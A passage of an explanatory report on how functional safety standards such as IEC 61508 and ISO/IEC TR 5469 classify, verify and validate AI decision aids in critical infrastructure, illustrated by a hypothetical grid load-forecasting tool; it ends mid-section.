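# Safety standards for AI-supported decisions in critical infrastructure: verification, validation and monitoring

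## What is being assured: AI in infrastructure decisions and the basics of functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Operators of power grids, railways, nuclear plants and similar systems apply IEC 61508, or standards derived from it, to the equipment that shuts a plant down or keeps trains apart. These operators now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make a growing number of decisions. Much of this AI is machine learning, in which a training program fits a model to example data instead of an engineer writing the rules that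 turn inputs into outputs.

IEC 61508 expects engineers to write down what a protective system must do and then show that the system does it. This is harder with a learned model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety also published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), attributes the difficulty to a missing specification. Developers select training data instead of writing one, so testers have no individual statements against which to check individual behaviours. Having a person make the final decision only partly helps, because that person may know the plant mainly through what the model displays.

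### Three arrangements of person and model

AI can enter an operator's decision in three ways:

- AI shapes what the operator sees. A model forecasts, estimates, scores, ranks or summarises, and a person works out what to do.
- AI recommends an action, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.
- AI acts. The model's output goes to the equipment, and no person approves each step.

An AI system in either of the first two roles is a decision aid. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), whose group includes staff of grid and rail operators, divide the roles a little differently in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Their first form, "AI-assisted full human control", covers both display and advice, as long as a person carries out every action. In the second, the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act. In the third, the operator directs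 autonomous routines and takes back finer control when something fails.

The distinction between display and advice matters for safety because an operator can recognise a recommendation and disagree with it, while few people think of disagreeing with a display. The boundary between advice and action is also less firm than it looks. When an operator has two minutes to decide and always takes the first item on a ranked list, the arrangement is close to automatic control, even if the procedure manual calls it advice.

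### Errors the operator cannot see

An AI-shaped representation is a forecast, state estimate, risk score, ranking or summary that an AI model produces and a person or program then acts on. The following example is hypothetical and recurs in later sections.

A company that runs a high-voltage grid has a decision aid in its control room. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a learned model takes in measured power flows, switch positions, weather and generation plans, and forecasts each line's load an hour ahead as a percentage of its capacity. Where it forecasts an overload, it ranks corrective actions, such as switching at a substation to reroute power or asking a generator to reduce output. The operator chooses an action and carries it out. Separate devices called protection relays measure the current in a line and open its circuit breakers when the current exceeds a set limit. They take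 no input from the aid, and the aid cannot change their settings.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for managing line congestion within the next 24 hours, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and leaves every action to the operator. They say it still needs, among other things, measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

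Suppose that a new wind farm has changed the flows in the illustrative grid, and that the training data contain nothing like the pattern it produces in a strong north wind. The model forecasts 88 percent loading for a line that will reach 106 percent. The screen shows the 88 in the same type and colour as the correct figures around it. The line is also missing from the ranked list, which includes only lines with a forecast overload, and nothing on the list indicates the omission.

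Operators can often spot a failed instrument because its needle sticks or its reading differs from that of the meter next to it. A forecast has no reading to be compared with until the hour it covers has passed. If the operator acts on it in the meantime, even the outcome reveals little about whether it was right. If the aid predicts an overload and none occurs after the operator reroutes power, the rerouting may have prevented it or the forecast may have been a false alarm.

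Such errors are also not spread evenly over the year. TR 5469 warns that training can overemphasize common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, which are when an operator most needs help. Explanations give limited protection, because a system's account of its own reasoning can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. The report also describes the opposite case, in which the machine is right and the person is mistaken. A driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because its cautious driving seems to make no sense.

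### Hazards, safety functions and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 uses the term "equipment under control" for the plant or machinery that could do harm. In the grid example, this is the lines, transformers and switchgear. A control system runs the equipment in normal service. Safety-related systems work alongside it to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when something goes wrong. A typical safety-related system consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve or circuit breaker.

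Engineers begin with a hazard and risk analysis. They list the events that could lead to harm and estimate the risk of each, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Harm covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. The standard concerns mainly the safety of people and the environment, but IEC also allows its use where a failure would have serious economic consequences. This matters for infrastructure, where the loss of supply may be a bigger danger than the equipment itself is to people nearby.

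Where the risk is too high, engineers specify a safety function, which is an action that achieves or maintains a safe state for one specific hazardous event. An overview of the standard by IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might burst, where a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Engineers derive this requirement from the hazard analysis. They derive a second requirement, how dependable the action must be, from the risk assessment and express it as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The vessel in the example requires SIL 2 and a 150-fold risk reduction.

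If an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without protection, a safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 cuts its frequency to about once in 800 years but does not make it less severe. This reduction falls under SIL 1, which covers factors of 10 to 100. Each further grade covers a range ten times higher. Each grade also has a numerical failure target, which is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

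A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a device or piece of software on its own. The claim that a forecasting model "is SIL 2" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies the hazardous event, the action that prevents it and the model's part in that action.

In the grid example, the relays clearly perform safety functions, but the status of the aid is less obvious. *Functional safety*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, separates protective systems from basic control systems, which companies design for flexible operation and production, and adds that accidents often result from failures of basic control. It places alarm systems, which alert an operator when a process is leaving its normal range, between the two. In limited cases, an alarm system can reduce risk so much that it may count as a protective system. The aid resembles an alarm system that forecasts an hour ahead. If the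 company claims no risk reduction from the aid in its safety analysis, the aid belongs with basic control. If the company treats overloads as rare because the aid warns of them in time, the aid and the operator together perform part of a safety function, and somebody has to show that they can perform it.

The IEC overview of IEC 61508 lists decision support tools "where erroneous results affect safety" among the standard's typical applications. Under the 2010 text, a person can form part of a safety-related system, but a note in its scope says the standard does not consider the related human factors requirements in detail.

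An aid that misses overloads can affect safety even where separate relays protect the lines, because the relays then have to act more often. Even when a relay correctly disconnects an overloaded line, the power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them in turn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues give this kind of cascade, which can end in a large blackout, as the reason congestion is dangerous. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a scale of usage levels, from A1 to D, for grading how an aid influences safety in this way.

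### Random and systematic failure

Engineers divide failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from degradation, such as a contact corroding or a capacitor drying out. Nobody can predict when a particular device will fail this way, but test and field data give a failure rate, and adding a second device lowers the chance of losing the function. Systematic failures have a definite cause in the design, the specification or a procedure, and only changing that cause removes them. If an engineer has set a relay's current limit too high, a second relay with the same setting will fail to trip in the same situation.

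According to the IEC overview, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, but systematic failures in complex systems became more important, which led to the invention of the SIL. The overview also reports an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44 percent of them, design and implementation in 15 percent, installation and commissioning in 6 percent, changes after commissioning in 20 percent, and operation and maintenance in 15 percent. The sample is small (44 percent of 34 is 15 incidents) and includes only cases where something had gone wrong, so it gives no failure rates. It does suggest looking first at the stages up to and including commissioning, where nearly two thirds of the incidents had their primary cause.

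A control system can produce hazardous outputs very reliably. *Functional safety in the Australian offshore petroleum industry* (2021), from Australia's offshore regulator NOPSEMA, draws attention to accidents in which a component worked as its designers intended, and locates the failure in the design process.

The errors of a learned model are mostly of this kind. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training will normally give the same output for the same input, so the 88 percent forecast in the grid example will recur whenever the same wind and flows do. Running a second copy of the model would not help, because it would normally make the same error. The error comes from missing training data and ends only when someone removes that cause. The errors may look random to the operator because the conditions that produce them come and go. TR 5469 likewise describes models that are often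 deterministic although their outputs seem probabilistic.

The IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. IEC 61508 therefore allows a developer who has met all of its requirements for a safety function to claim that the numerical target has been reached. This claim is based on industry experience that certain ways of specifying, designing and testing keep systematic faults out. That experience is extensive for conventional software, but it cannot show whether the same methods keep faults out of a trained model.

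### The safety lifecycle

Because systematic failures can enter at any stage, IEC 61508 sets requirements for the whole life of a system. In condensed form the overall safety lifecycle runs as follows:

1. Concept and scope: engineers describe the plant and its surroundings and draw the boundary of the analysis.
2. Hazard and risk analysis.
3. Safety requirements and their allocation: each safety function receives a description and a SIL, and the engineers assign it to a protective system or to some other measure.
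4. Realisation: hardware and software teams design and build the system, with a more detailed lifecycle for the software.
5. Installation, commissioning and safety validation.
6. Operation, maintenance and repair, with periodic proof tests to uncover hidden faults.
7. Modification and retrofit, which send the work back to whichever earlier phase the change affects.
8. Decommissioning.

IEC's 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, which has the same title, puts validation planning before realisation so that the people who test the system cannot fit their criteria to whatever the builders delivered. Verification takes place in every phase. At chosen points, assessors carry out a functional safety assessment to judge whether the system has achieved the functional safety and integrity it needs.

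The relays in the grid example fit this scheme well. They may stay in service for years with only a few changes, and each change can have its own analysis. A forecasting model, by contrast, loses accuracy as the grid changes. Its supplier may want to retrain it every month, and each retraining is a modification under the lifecycle. TR 5469 warns against the alternative, a model that keeps improving itself in service, because its behaviour moves steadily away from what the engineers tested.

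### Verification and the two meanings of validation

Verification means showing that the output of a development step meets the requirements set for that step. For example, a reviewer verifies a design document against its requirements, and a tester verifies code against its design. Validation means showing that the finished system meets the safety needs of its intended use. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on the definitions, illustrates the difference with two companies. One sells a box for a certain task and verifies that the box performs it. The other wants to build the box into a larger system and validates that it performs the task under that system's conditions.

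*Verification and Validation (V&V)* also points out that IEC 61508 has no term for software that passes both verification and validation but still fails to meet the need. This can happen because a note to the standard's definition of validation ties it to the written safety requirements specification. Software can satisfy that specification completely and still behave badly in a situation its writers never thought of. This is a known weakness in edge cases for conventional software, but it is a much more central problem for a learned model, which operates in conditions that nobody has listed completely.

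"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning. Developers commonly divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set, periodically measure its error on the validation set, and stop training when that error no longer falls. They may also use the validation set to choose between versions of the model. They keep the test set aside for a final measurement. A note in TR 5469 therefore distinguishes the two usages, describing validation in machine learning as a check on whether the model has converged, so that training can end. Convergence is a precondition for testing and does not guarantee the quality of the product.

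For example, the supplier of the grid aid might write that the model "has passed validation with a mean error of 2 percent". A safety engineer may take this to mean that the aid is fit for use in the control room. But it only means that the forecasts were off by an average of 2 percent on one portion of past data. The developers picked the model that did best on that portion, so its error on other data is probably higher. The validation also did not cover the new wind farm, figures that reach the screen late, or what operators do with those figures.

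An average can also hide the cases that matter. If the error is 1.8 percent in 99 percent of hours and 20 percent in the rest, the mean is still about 2 percent, but there are some 88 bad hours a year, and they may well be the stormy ones. According to the committee behind TR 5469, better accuracy suggests better quality but is not usually enough to ensure the required safety properties. In the following sections, validation has its functional safety meaning unless the text explicitly refers to training.

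### Who writes the standards, and what force they have

The IEC is a federation of national committees for electrical and electronic technology. Its subcommittee 65A, "System aspects", maintains IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the version for the process industry. National bodies mirror this structure. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a committee of the British Standards Institution shadows 65A and supplies Britain's input, and industry groups nominate members to it. IEC 61508 is a basic safety publication, which other committees are to use when they write standards for their own sectors. Examples of such standards are IEC 61513 for nuclear plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

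The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields, including road vehicles, for which its committees have written their own documents on safety and AI. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) is responsible for AI. SC 42 produced TR 5469. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reports that it did so in liaison with a task force from the team that maintains IEC 61508. Experts on learned models and experts on protective systems nevertheless sit on different committees, each with its own timetable.

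The documents differ in force. IEC's *International Standards and other publications* distinguishes normative publications, which set out agreed characteristics that a product or system has to fulfil, from informative ones, which provide background and guidelines. Three types matter here:

- An International Standard, such as IEC 61508, contains requirements and has the broadest international agreement behind it.
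- A technical specification (TS) also contains requirements, but on a subject that is still developing or on which full agreement is not yet possible. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, is of this type. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes its first part as a set of requirements for use together with functional safety standards. The third part, with examples of application, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period on it closed in April 2026.
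- A technical report (TR) gives information only. TR 5469 describes problems and possible methods, and a supplier cannot conform to it, because it contains nothing to conform to.

IEC 61508 is about to change. Voting on the final text of part 1 of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), the new edition clarifies its scope on AI, human factors and security, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. For a learned model, much will then depend on TS 22440.

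Most of these documents are voluntary. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use and leaves certificates of conformity to independent certification bodies. A standard gains force when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. HSE treats the British edition of IEC 61508 as the general benchmark of good practice, and its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* explains that recognised good practice, appropriately applied, satisfies the law. A British plant operator who departs from the standard should therefore expect to explain why. Contracts can enforce a standard more directly. A grid company that buys relays can write IEC 61508 and a SIL into the purchase order and refuse delivery if the evidence is missing. Writing TR 5469 into an order for a forecasting aid gives the company no similar grounds for refusal, because the technical report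 sets no requirements for the supplier to meet.

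## How the standards classify AI by its role and by how well it can be assured

TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. The usage level describes the role AI plays in relation to a safety function, and the technology class describes how far known methods can assure the AI. The drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508 use part of this classification to define which software the standard covers.

### AI in the standards before 2024

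IEC 61508-3:2010, the part of the standard on software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for software architecture. The entry concerns programs that predict or correct faults while a system is running. The technique has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is graded "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use it at those levels after explaining the reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. The entry doesn't cover other uses of AI, such as forecasting line loads with a learned model.

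While the committee was still drafting TR 5469, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, found "no usable information" on AI in IEC 61508. They also reported that there were no plans to cover AI in the revision then under way. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, published their findings in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. According to TR 5469, published in January 2024, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI at all, and some explicitly forbid it.

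A general ban is hard to apply sensibly because the committee defines an AI model very broadly, as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process. TR 5469 lists simple linear functions among its examples, and engineers have used these in protective systems for decades. A useful rule therefore has to classify AI by whether existing methods can handle it.

### Usage levels

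TR 5469 has six usage levels. The grid examples in this list are illustrative.

- **A1:** AI is part of a safety-related system, and the function can make decisions automatically. For example, a model detects a dangerous overload and opens the circuit breaker.
- **A2:** AI is part of a safety-related system, but the function cannot make decisions automatically. A model inside the protection system might report that a current sensor is probably faulty.
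- **B1:** Engineers use AI only while developing a safety-related system, and the function they develop can make decisions automatically. An AI tool might propose the current limits for the relays.
- **B2:** Engineers use AI only during development, and the function they develop cannot make decisions automatically. A tool might write part of the code for a sensor-fault alarm.
- **C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act.
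- **D:** AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because developers have sufficiently segregated the AI and controlled its behaviour. Running it in a sandbox, a closed software environment, is one way to do this.

The level does not measure how much harm a failure could do. KAN's article points out that the scheme leaves out the actual risk of the whole system. A model that stops a warehouse door and one that shuts down a chemical reactor can both be at level A1, so the hazard analysis and the SIL have to account for the difference in risk.

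Developers who use AI at level B will also have to consider a new annex on "software off-line support tools" in the third edition of IEC 61508. In IEC's 2025 draft of part 3, this annex covers planning a tool's qualification, classifying the tool in the context of its use and drawing confidence from its usage history. A relay engineer who adopts current limits proposed by an AI tool would need this kind of evidence, even though no AI runs in the relay.

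### Technology classes

Class I is for AI that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, existing standards are not enough and no known methods achieve that reduction.

An engineer might forecast the load on a line with a linear formula in which every additional 100 megawatts from a wind farm adds 31 megawatts to the line. The engineer can check that share by calculating it from the electrical properties of the network. Such a formula can be class I, even if a training program found the 31. TR 5469 allows this classification where engineers analyse and verify learned parameters afterwards, or turn them into validated engineering knowledge. An engineer cannot check a neural network with two million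 parameters in the same way, because its individual parameters do not normally correspond to anything an engineer can calculate. TR 5469 describes deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, as more likely to be class II or III.

One product can contain components of several classes. The program libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are conventional software, so developers can review them under IEC 61508-3 and treat them as class I. A certificate for these libraries would assure a grid company that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not that the parameters produce a correct forecast when the north wind is strong.

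In KAN's article, Steimers and Bömer object that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, even though TR 5469 was written because those standards do not address AI. They would prefer to assess AI by the properties of the technology that TR 5469 discusses separately, such as the complexity that makes a deep learning system impossible to describe fully.

A defender of the scheme could answer that an engineer mainly needs to know what evidence is obtainable, which does depend on the available methods. The objection still matters in practice, because two assessors may disagree about whether the additional methods for a model are sufficient. One will then call it class II and the other class III, and the scheme offers no measurement to settle the matter. A model can also move from class III to class II without changing, if researchers develop a method that assessors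 accept.

### What each combination permits

The committee combines the two scales in an example table. Levels A1 to C have the same entries, so they share a row here.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing functional safety concepts can apply | Existing concepts plus an appropriate set of additional requirements | No suitable properties and methods known in January 2024 | No |
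| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Possible |

A class II model may need different evidence at A1 than at C, even though the two levels share an entry. TR 5469 notes that the effectiveness of additional methods varies between applications and usage levels, and leaves developers to establish the right set for each. The class III entry describes the state of knowledge and does not prohibit anything, but in practice a developer who builds a class III model into a safety function has no recognised evidence to give an assessor.

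For class II, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. In the grid example, developers might require the data to cover strong north winds with the new wind farm running, and accept the data only if they include a minimum number of such hours. Together, the criteria must fit a general standard of acceptable risk that does not depend on the technology, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

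Only level D allows learning during operation. At the other levels, a grid company could retrain its forecasting model every month if engineers fixed the parameters and tested the new version before releasing it, but it could not use a model that adjusts its parameters after every forecast. A later passage on automation in TR 5469 is less strict. For levels A to C, it calls only for very careful consideration of systems that change their own behaviour. The restriction in the table is the safer guide because a test result applies only to the version tested.

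### Where the grid aid belongs

If the grid aid reroutes power without waiting for an operator, its level depends on what the company claims for it. Assume that without the aid, a line would reach the relay's limit 12 times a year, and that the relay fails to disconnect it once in every 1,000 times. An overload would then continue unchecked about once in 83 years. If the aid reduces the 12 events a year to 2, this would happen once in 500 years.

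A company that can tolerate one unchecked overload in 50 years does not need the aid to reach its target. The aid only lowers the demand rate, which is TR 5469's example of level C. If a company using the same software can tolerate only one in 400 years, it needs the aid to reach its target, and an assessor could reasonably insist on A1. The supplier could cite the same example in favour of level C, because the aid still lowers the demand rate. However, a note to the definition of level C describes AI at that level as providing additional risk reduction, with a failure that "is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". This does not fit an aid on which the target depends.

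In a second version, the model looks for faults in the relays' current sensors instead of forecasting loads. If it runs inside the protection system and only reports its findings, it is at A2. TR 5469 warns that the evaluation can change with how important the diagnosis is, since it may be critical to functional safety or one small contribution among many. If the model can itself switch a suspect relay out of service, there is a strong case for A1. If it runs on a copy of the data and only suggests maintenance visits, level C is more plausible. The third edition of IEC 61508 also introduces requirements for diagnostic functions in part 2, which covers hardware, and part 3 refers to part 2 for the software in those functions.

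The original aid, which ranks actions for an operator to choose from, is harder to classify because the definitions of the usage levels mention automated decision-making but not a person who decides with the help of AI. If the company claims no risk reduction from the aid, level C fits. If it claims some, the aid is part of a safety function without automated decision-making, which is A2 by the wording of the definitions. But if the operator always accepts the first item on the list, the aid works much like A1. TR 5469 places a related tool, which simulates the outcomes of different decisions for a human supervisor, at level C or D. This is lenient if the supervisor is the last safeguard and relies on the simulation to recognise a bad decision.

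Finally, suppose the company puts the aid on a separate computer that receives grid data over a one-way connection and can only show forecasts on a screen. Level C fits better than level D, because the aid can still affect the safety function through the operator. An operator who reads a forecast of 88 percent and leaves the line alone has changed the demand on the relays, even though the computer cannot send anything to them or to the control system. Level D would be correct during a trial in which the aid runs but nobody in the control room sees its output.

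At level C, recognised methods cover the aid only if it has fixed parameters and belongs to class I or II, whereas at level D it can be of any class and can keep learning. A company that considers only the cables when choosing between C and D could therefore put a constantly changing class III model in front of its operators and describe it as consistent with TR 5469.

### Information for end users

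Even if everyone agrees that an aid is at level C, TR 5469 may offer no method for it. The report refers to three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and "information for end users". It concentrates on protective devices and states that it provides no methodology for AI in the other two steps.

TR 5469 does not explain what the phrase about end users includes. On a narrow reading, the phrase means a manufacturer's instructions and warnings about remaining dangers, such as a manual or a label on a machine. A control-room aid would then fall outside the exclusion, particularly if its operator is part of a safety-related system. On a broader reading, the phrase also includes a forecast that warns an operator of an approaching overload, whoever produces it and however often it changes. The exclusion would then cover the many decision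 aids that only inform people.

The narrow reading makes less difference than a supplier might hope. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-3 includes human-computer interface functions in safety-related software. If the aid forms part of a safety function, developers would therefore have to specify and test the software that draws its screen, for example by requiring it to show a new forecast within five seconds. TR 5469 gives methods for assessing the model that produces the forecast. An engineer could follow both documents and still not learn whether an operator will notice that an endangered line is missing from the ranked list. Finding out requires validation with operators, but the 2025 draft of part 1 keeps the 2010 edition's note that the standard does not consider human factors in detail.

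The three steps are also in order of priority, and information comes last, after design and protective devices. A company that spent less on relays because its new aid warns operators well would be replacing a higher-priority measure with a lower-priority one.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 drafts bring the technology classes into IEC 61508 under the name "software technology classes", with definitions in part 4 (IEC, 2025). They do not bring in the usage levels in the same way. The scope of part 1 has a different rule for each class:

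- The standard applies to class I software.
- It applies to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- It does not list class III software.

A note adds that a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A chip maker could therefore show that random faults in a processor are rare enough for SIL 3 and sell the processor for running neural networks. The SIL 3 claim would be legitimate, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a claim about the network.

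The drafts are inconsistent. The scope of part 3 lists classes I, II and III as software to which the document applies. Its notes refer to TR 5469 and TS 22440 "for further details" but do not make the additional requirements a condition. A supplier of a class III model could quote this passage to argue that the software requirements cover its product, but the argument would be weak because part 3 is for use only together with part 1, and part 3's foreword limits everything on AI to references to outside guidance. The two parts also cite different clause numbers for the same definitions, which suggests that the editors had not finished aligning them.

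The final text of part 3 reached the formal approval stage in June 2026, and voting on parts 1 and 3 closed together in November. After the vote, the catalogue still listed both parts as in development. The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027.

It is uncertain whether the rule for each class survived the last round of editing. IEC's summary of the final draft of part 1 still includes a clarification of the scope by software technology class, but does not repeat the condition for class II. The list of main changes in part 3 no longer includes AI. It does include an annex on "data driven systems", but in the 2025 draft that annex deals with software that engineers adapt through configuration data, such as signalling software into which they enter a station's track layout, rather than with machine learning.

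### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The original proposal for TS 22440 argued that the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively and that this makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A joint working group of experts from SC 42 and IEC subcommittee 65A is writing the specification.

TS 22440 has three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, part 2 gives guidance on them, and part 3, as described by BSI, the British standards body, provides examples of application. All three address the same uses of AI:

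- AI within a safety-related function
- conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI
- AI as a tool for designing, developing and verifying safety-related functions

These uses correspond roughly to level A, to a plant in which separate relays protect against an AI system's errors, and to level B. None of them involves using AI to inform an operator, so the scope does not obviously close the gap that TR 5469 leaves for decision aids.

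The catalogue entries for parts 1 and 2 show only that they were registered as new projects on 6 May 2024. These entries may be out of date, since part 3 is already a committee draft. A committee draft still needs further work and approval before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the specification it relies on. If it does, a supplier offering a class II neural network that detects overloads and disconnects lines at SIL 2 could not show full conformity, because the requirements that must be met in combination with IEC 61508 would still be unpublished. The supplier could agree with a customer to use TR 5469 or a draft of TS 22440 in the meantime. An assessor could review the resulting evidence, but a successful review would not establish conformity with the new edition.

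The supplier could instead put a conventional relay in charge of the disconnection and keep the network outside the safety function. This would be the better design for many grid uses anyway. Less helpfully, the supplier might argue for class I because it needs no additional specification, claiming that engineers have analysed and verified the learned parameters. Engineers can do this convincingly for the linear formula with its 31 megawatts. For a neural network, a customer should ask exactly what they analysed and what they compared it with.

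### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can respond to requests on many subjects. Suppose the grid company uses one to summarise the last hour's alarms for the next shift. There is a strong case for placing the model in class III. The developers did not choose the training data with the grid's hazards in mind, and the company probably does not know what those data were. Alarm texts and operators' questions vary so widely that it is hard to state the conditions in which the model is meant to work. Many summaries of the same hour could be acceptable, so a tester has no single correct answer to compare with the output.

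A narrower task strengthens the case for class II. The company could fix the model version and have the model only assign each alarm to one of 20 categories. Testers could then label alarms with the correct category and count the model's errors, although such tests have limits. The company would still have to show that its additional methods achieve the necessary risk reduction, and a low error rate on past alarms would not be enough to show this.

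The restriction on learning during operation also becomes harder to interpret. A language model can keep the same parameters while the program around it saves operators' corrections and adds them to later requests. No training takes place, but the assistant's answers in June may differ from those engineers tested in January. The restriction is meant to keep the system in use the same as the one that was tested, so stored corrections should count as learning. A supplier that replaces the model without notice creates the same problem.

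Companies may try to avoid the question of class by checking the model's output with conventional software. For example, a language model might propose switching operations, and a separate program might simulate the resulting power flows and reject any proposal that overloads a line. The checking program can be class I, and the safety claim can rest on it. If it blocked every harmful influence, it might count as the control of behaviour that level D requires, and the language model's class would no longer matter. But the program can only check the proposals it receives, so every proposal the operator sees can pass even if the model has left out the one operation that would have prevented a blackout.

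## From hazards to requirements when behaviour is learned from data

Engineers who build a conventional protective system link each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to a part of the design, and each part of the design to a test. The term for this is traceability. For one of the relays in the grid example, the links might look like this:

- **Hazard:** a line carries too much current, heats up, sags and touches a tree.
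- **Requirement:** the relay opens the circuit breaker within 10 seconds when the current exceeds 1,200 amperes.
- **Design:** a routine in the relay's software compares each measurement with the limit.
- **Test:** a technician feeds in 1,210 amperes and times the breaker.

The engineers know which routine to examine if the test fails and which test to repeat if somebody later changes the limit. An assessor can also trace a line of code back to the hazard that justifies it.

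### Why training breaks the chain

The developer of a learned model supplies examples and a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors on those examples into a single number. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make that number small. A common loss function is the squared error. For a line that reaches 106 percent, it penalises forecasts of 88 percent and 124 percent equally, because both are 18 points off. But the low forecast misses an overload, while the high one leads at worst to an unnecessary action. The loss function reflects this difference only if the developer builds it in.

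TR 5469 lists five problems for verification and validation, two of which break the link between hazards and requirements. One is the lack of a specification, because the training data and the loss function contain no individual statements to which engineers could trace a behaviour. Even a clear goal may not help much. A developer can require a car to detect all pedestrians on the road, but then has to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

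Some requirements still apply when behaviour is learned from data. For instance, IEC standards for sensors that detect people specify that a certain number of measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply this to both learned and conventional detectors. In such cases they can still trace the hazard to the requirement and the test, but not to the part of the design that fulfils the requirement.

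The chain also breaks because developers cannot separate the mitigations inside one model. In conventional software, they usually design mitigations for different risks so that they do not interfere with each other, and testers can evaluate each one separately. Suppose the developers of the grid aid add 500 hours of north-wind storms to the training data to correct the forecast of 88 percent. Retraining can change every parameter, so forecasts for calm winter evenings may get worse. The developers therefore have to repeat all their earlier tests, including those for hazards unrelated to wind.

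A network divided into modules is easier to trace and verify, according to TR 5469. The grid company could train a separate model for storms. It would then need a requirement for switching between the models, since a switching error would mean using the wrong model during a storm.

### Which harms count

Functional safety centres on injury and environmental damage, but infrastructure also fails when it stops providing its service. A power cut can harm people indirectly, for example when a ventilator's battery runs out or the traffic lights at a busy junction go dark.

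The scope of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes a clause on serious economic consequences, but it applies only to systems that protect "equipment or product". The clause is optional and does not mention continuity of supply, although a grid company could argue that electricity is its product. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition has the same wording.

The company could also count a blackout as a hazardous event because of the injuries that follow from it. A hazardous event is any event that may result in harm, and the harm need not be immediate. Whether engineers look for blackouts depends largely on where they draw the boundary of the equipment under control, which TR 5469 says can be a system as well as an individual device. If they draw it around the regional network instead of one line, they will look for blackouts as well as burnt conductors and fallen cables.

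This choice affects what counts as a safe state. Many protective systems make a plant safe by switching it off. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects the line, but losing supply harms customers. A model that recommended disconnecting lines at the slightest doubt would prevent equipment damage but cause power cuts. The company therefore needs to treat damaged equipment and lost supply as separate hazards, each with its own tolerable frequency. IEC 61508 leaves each sector to choose its own integrity levels.

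Loss of supply also spreads to other sectors. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications, while the operators of these networks increasingly depend on AI. A blackout could disable the data centre that runs the forecasting aid while operators are trying to restore supply. An analysis limited to the company's own lines could easily miss this dependency.

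### The three-stage realization principle

For class II models, TR 5469 proposes restoring the missing links through a "three-stage realization principle", whose stages are data, knowledge and processing. For each stage, developers divide each desired property into topics, choose methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods.

One worked example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. One of its desirable properties is "specifiability", which concerns how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. At the knowledge stage, this property leads to a data set specification and a labelling policy. In a sample policy for labelling lane boundaries, two people independently mark the boundaries in every image, and a third person repeats the work on a random 10 percent of the images.

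Criteria of this kind are better than "detect all pedestrians" because an assessor can check them. But they apply to the data, and labellers could agree perfectly on a set of images that contains no wheelchairs.

According to a note on the diagram of the three stages, the diagram omits feedback loops, which matter for AI that is closely tied to decisions or changes the real situation. The grid aid fits both descriptions. If operators relieve a line whenever the aid forecasts an overload, the records will show few overloads on that line. A model retrained on these records could learn that the line seldom overloads and stop warning about it.

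### The operating domain and the four data criteria

The connection between the data and the hazard analysis begins with the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers define it as precisely as possible, either as a range of inputs, such as wind speeds up to 30 metres per second, or as a profile of real use. They then identify which parts of the data correspond to each risk. TR 5469 sets out four criteria for the result:

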